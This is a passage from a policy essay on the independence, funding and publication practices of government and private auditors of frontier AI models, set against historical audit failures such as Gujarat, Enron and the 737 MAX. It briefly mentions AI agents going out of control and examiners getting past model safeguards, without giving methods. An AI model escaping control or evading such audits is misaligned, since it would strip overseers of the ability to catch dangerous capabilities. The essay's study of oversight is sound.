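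Automated testers need checking, though. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol made errors when it analysed the records of other agents, and AI graders did badly in the international network's joint tests. If Tarn-3 helped to build the range that tested Tarn-4, both might miss the same way into it. Automation will probably save much routine work, but somebody still has to decide what the test should measure and whether the result makes sense.

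Public bodies can also share tests. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Private firms have also built hard tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in the company's suite, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones. A suite with unsolved levels can measure several generations of models, whereas a range with a single goal can't measure further progress once a model reaches that goal every time. Sharing a secret test makes a leak more likely with each new user, and if every institute used the same range, its mistakes would affect all their results.

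Short-term appointments could ease the staff shortage. DSIT has an exchange programme that brings in outside experts, and Kratsios wants CAISI to recruit people for "tours of duty". Engineers who have just left a developer know how current models work and which tests have become too easy for them. Their knowledge will go out of date within a year or two, so this helps only if the government can keep replacing them.

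Budgets are rising as well. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) confirms the extra £120 million for AISI but does not give the period it covers. Spread over four years, the money would add £30 million a year, an increase of about 45%. In the United States, a House bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million.

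These are large increases for a government department. But if the length of the tasks that models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold over the same year, and the computing needed to test them would rise nearly as fast. Falling prices would offset part of this. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's typical Zero Energy run cost 61% less than its predecessor's. Money can probably keep AISI's tests thorough for some time, but it is less likely to keep them ahead of the models, because design and checking delay the building of a range as much as cost does.

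AISI could help settle the question by publishing a record for each new range, with the date work began, the date of first use, a forecast of when a model would complete it, and the date one did. If the next few ranges remained uncompleted for longer than they took to build, the optimists would have good evidence. If models kept completing them at first use, even with bigger budgets and more automation, it would be hard to argue that public testers were keeping up.

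AISI could also retest the same models six months after release, with larger budgets and better methods. The difference between the two results would show how much the original test had missed. A small difference would suggest that four weeks of testing before a launch is enough. A jump like the one from two hours to 14 would mean that officials had based their decisions on a serious underestimate.

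Real incidents offer a check on evaluations that does not depend on the testers' own methods. The October Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate cases of agents going out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. For each case, the unit could check whether an earlier evaluation had shown the model could do what it did. If the answer was usually no, AISI would know that its tests were missing dangerous abilities, however quickly it was building new tests.

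## Can the auditor say no, and does anyone have to listen?

Suppose an examiner has good access and an up-to-date test, and a week before launch she finds that Tarn-3 can shut down a hospital's network. If Tarn pays her, a harsh report may cost her the contract. If she works for a government that has just praised Tarn as a national success, her superiors may want a gentler report or none at all. Even if neither applies, she may hold back because she wants Tarn to give her access to Tarn-4 next year.

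An auditor can therefore lack independence from the company or the government of the day, or be swayed by its wish to keep its access. Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others. AISI takes no fees from developers but needs their goodwill for access, as METR did at OpenAI. A licensed auditor with a legal right to see Tarn's records would worry less about access, but Tarn would still choose and pay the auditor.

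The GAO, which tested four chatbots in spring 2026, comes closest to having all three kinds of independence. The companies don't pay it, it didn't need their permission, and its head serves a 15-year term and answers to Congress, so the White House cannot easily stop it from publishing. But it could test only what any customer could access.

### When the polluter stopped choosing the auditor

The best evidence on what happens when companies pay their auditors comes from Indian factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to submit a yearly audit by a certified firm, which the plant hired and paid. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could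 audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when an honest one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half for a new system, in which they assigned auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

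Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely showed pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. The new system cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants reduced it most. The average effect was modest; if pollution levels followed a bell curve, it would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd.

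In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more truthfully under the new system, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because a plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no repeat visits, and firms with a reputation for leniency would still win business if auditors were not randomly assigned.

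The old system is as instructive for AI as the new one, because more than a quarter of the old system's audits were false even though it had certified auditors, compulsory rotation and the threat of losing a certificate. The federal FRONTIER Act relies on a similar threat and lets developers choose their auditors.

The new system would be harder to copy. The colleges used the same equipment as the auditors and compared their numbers with the auditors'. When three governments tested Llama's reading comprehension, they got different scores without anybody cheating, so different results from two AI audits would be weak evidence of dishonesty. Repeat checks would work better on plain facts, such as how many accounts can copy Tarn's weights.

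Random checks also deter best when each auditor has many clients. A team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year. If it falsified every report and each had a one-in-five chance of being checked, the chance that at least one would be checked is about 96%. For an AI auditor with two clients, that chance would be 36%. A government would do better to repeat part of every frontier audit than to check audits at random.

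### Arthur Andersen and the audit regulator

Accounting had a similar conflict of interest. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Early the next year, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's experts on accounting standards, objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the work.

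Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. A jury convicted its auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice after the firm's staff shredded documents, and Andersen stopped auditing listed companies in August 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine or ban them. Most of its money comes from a levy on listed companies, so no single company can punish it by withholding a fee. The act also stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. But companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supported requiring companies to change auditors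 regularly, but that the idea failed.

The PCAOB's record is mixed. In 2023, its inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, though they deliberately picked many risky ones. The audit firm KPMG obtained secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, partly by hiring the board's staff, and paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. A developer that learned AISI's test questions in advance would gain a similar advantage.

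An AI version of the board, which Brundage and colleagues want, could also stop auditors from selling advice to the companies they audit. But it might find it hard to use its strongest penalty, taking away an auditor's licence. After Andersen collapsed, only four very large accounting firms remained, and banning another would have left many companies without an auditor. If only two or three firms could audit frontier models, a government would be even more reluctant to ban one.

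### Boeing's checks on Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected Boeing employees approve parts of the company's designs on its behalf, partly because it lacks the staff to check everything itself. People usually argue for private AI auditors on the same grounds. The FAA eventually delegated most of the certification work for the 737 MAX.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In 2016, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about the change. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived those officials, though a jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In an internal survey from 2016, 39% of the Boeing employees doing work delegated by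 the FAA had reported undue pressure.

AI developers also change their products after an outsider looks at them, and an examiner who relies on a company's staff will learn of a change only if those staff tell her. Congress tightened the FAA's system in 2020, giving the agency more say over who does the delegated work and allowing fines for managers who interfere. A government that used Tarn's engineers as examiners would need similar rules.

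In one respect, the comparison makes the arrangements for AI look stronger than they are, because no American or British official has to certify Tarn-3. Boeing could not sell the MAX without the FAA's certificate, and the FAA eventually grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

### CAISI's year

CAISI does not depend on developers for its budget, but its staff work for an administration with strong views about the companies they test. In April 2026, the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, then replaced him within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder account, in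 which Burns was still completing his onboarding when the department chose Chris Fall, a science official from Trump's first term.

Burns had just left Anthropic, one of the companies he would test, and that was a reasonable concern. But he could have stayed out of decisions about Anthropic, and his career was public knowledge when the department chose him. If the dispute with Anthropic was the real reason for his removal, removing him made CAISI more dependent on the government and did little to protect it from the industry.

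In May, the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation, according to Transformer. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out Trump's order on frontier AI. CAISI was to continue testing models and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, links the pause to fears that people would use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

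Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to CNA's *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*, though an official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

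The autumn change of name seems to have mattered less, because NIST describes the centre's role in much the same terms as before.

A bigger change may have followed. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported on 8 November that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI.

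Some publication continued despite the halt. CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, and NIST announced that CAISI had issued guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing. But the guidance doesn't show what any particular model can do, and criticising a Chinese open-weight model is relatively easy, because CAISI doesn't depend on the developer for access and has less reason to fear a complaint to the White House.

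### Whether closeness to the White House helps

Defenders of the new arrangement told the Associated Press that it could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI did need more influence. It seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the government took them offline in June, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on what the models could do. But according to Transformer, CAISI's work had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and other people close to Trump.

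Britain offers some support for the defence. Jade Leung is both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, and the interim director AISI appointed in 2025 had worked at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. These connections probably helped AISI's warnings reach Prime Minister Burnham. But AISI published its letter to him, so anyone could compare its advice with what he did. An informal arrangement may leave no such record. If a White House aide asked CAISI to soften a report on Tarn-3, Congress might never learn that an earlier version existed.

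Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. By early December, no public evidence had emerged that anyone had altered a finding, though the halt in publication would make such evidence hard to obtain. The extra money was still only hoped for in November. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more funding. That may mean that CAISI's tests are useful, or that OpenAI prefers a tester without legal powers to a regulator.

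The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would write CAISI's existing role into law and order a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to another department, such as Energy, State or War, because the Commerce Department's mission is to promote economic growth. Moving it to the Department of War would replace that conflict of interest with another, since the military wants to use the models.

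A law could make CAISI harder to abolish, but a president would probably still have a large say in who runs it. Even the PCAOB has this problem, as its chair resigned in July 2025 at the request of the new head of the SEC. A legal duty to publish might therefore protect CAISI's findings better than a fixed term for its director, because Congress would notice a missing report.

### Publication or secrecy

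Trump's order lets the director of the NSA decide when to share the agency's assessments with developers and researchers. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected to the halt at CAISI in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, *CAISI Letter* (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He accepted the security concerns but wanted CAISI to publish as much as possible, because open findings help other researchers and warn American businesses about unsafe Chinese models. Mahasenan adds in *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (2026) that publication can improve the reputation of companies that cooperate.

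The choice is easier once one separates the parts of a report, because they differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker.

| Information about Tarn-3 | Value to a hospital | Value to an attacker | When to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version tested, dates and level of access | Shows what "tested by the government" means | Almost none | At launch |
| How often it broke into test networks | Helps the hospital choose a product and plan its defences | Some, because it identifies a capable model | At launch, or after a short warning to defenders |
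| How the examiner got past its safeguards | Little | A great deal | After a fix, if ever |
| The exact test tasks | Little | Some, and Tarn could train the next model on them | After the examiner stops using them |

Security researchers who find a software flaw often give the company 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. This long-standing compromise may need to change for AI models, because some weaknesses may take longer to fix and nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. An examiner might instead disclose by a fixed date that a weakness exists but keep the method secret.

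GAO went further and withheld which chatbot had done what, which made its report much less useful to anyone choosing between them.

The White House kept the rules of its AI tests from the public, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reviewed them, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

A tester without legal powers risks losing access when it publishes, because a developer embarrassed by one report may not share its next model. A fixed rule would reduce this risk. If AISI's agreement with every developer required a published summary of each test within 30 days, Tarn would have less reason to treat a critical summary as hostile. Tarn could still refuse to sign, but it would have to do so before it knew the result.

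### What should follow a bad finding

Honest reporting worked in Gujarat partly because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity. It reserved the harshest penalties for plants far above the pollution limit, and Duflo and colleagues think this explains why the dirtiest plants cleaned up most. CAISI has no such power behind it. Transformer notes that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. AISI is in much the same position. The EU can impose fines, but as of early December it had not fined a frontier developer under the AI Act.

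There is no clear public case of a published finding from AISI or CAISI stopping or delaying a release. One reason is that findings can be published too late, as when the two institutes published their results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after its launch. Private findings have had more effect. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, and a private warning from Amazon led the government to take Mythos and Fable offline. A developer that expects a bad report may also fix its model before the report is published, an effect that outsiders cannot see.

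An auditor's findings can influence decisions even if the auditor can't enforce them. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot make anyone follow its advice. When it sends a recommendation to the Transportation Department, the law gives the department 90 days to answer in writing and explain any refusal. The board says recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. A similar law for AI could require Tarn to answer a serious finding before release, in a response signed by a director. Tarn could still go ahead with the release, but a court could read its response if a hospital later sued.

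A written answer is not enough if the examiner has found that a model could cause mass casualties. Someone then needs the power to hold the release, and it matters what happens if that person does nothing. After the first 737 MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA could have grounded the aircraft, but it had already told pilots how to respond to the fault. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second one crashed three months after the analysis.

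A law could reverse that default for AI. If an audit found danger above an agreed level, the release would be paused for, say, 14 days. The model could then go on sale unless a regulator extended the pause and gave reasons. A faulty test would sometimes delay a harmless model, so Tarn would need a quick appeal. But an official who was busy, or afraid of a powerful company, could no longer let a dangerous model through just by failing to act.

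### What would settle the question

Researchers could repeat the Gujarat experiment with AI auditors. Suppose they expected the same effect, a fall in false passes from 29% to 6%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of significance, each group would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.29 × 0.71 + 0.06 × 0.94) ÷ 0.23² ≈ 39 audits.

An experiment comparing auditors paid by companies with auditors paid from a central fund would need nearly 80 audits, and more if a few auditors did most of them. There are too few frontier developers for this, so the experiment would have to use ordinary AI products, such as recruitment tools. Half the companies would choose and pay their own auditors, the fund would pay randomly assigned auditors for the rest, and a separate team would repeat every audit. If the two groups of auditors were equally accurate, the objection to companies paying their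 auditors would be much weaker.

Political control is harder to test by experiment, but AISI and CAISI often examine the same American models, so their findings can be compared. If AISI repeatedly reported serious faults while CAISI published nothing or something much milder, critics who say CAISI is politically controlled would have a strong case. A harsh CAISI report on an American company in favour with the White House would be good evidence against that claim.

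Britain could record when each developer shares its models with AISI, and how much it shares, to find out whether AISI loses access for being candid. If a developer began sharing later or sharing less after a critical report, while its rivals did not, Parliament would have a good reason to pass a law on access.

The examiners' unpublished findings could show whether developers act on them. Before each launch, AISI and CAISI could file their serious findings with a court or a national archive, to be opened a year later with a record of what the developer changed. Voluntary testing would look much stronger if developers had fixed nearly all the faults before release. If they had knowingly released models with serious faults, it would be hard to argue against a power to delay releases.
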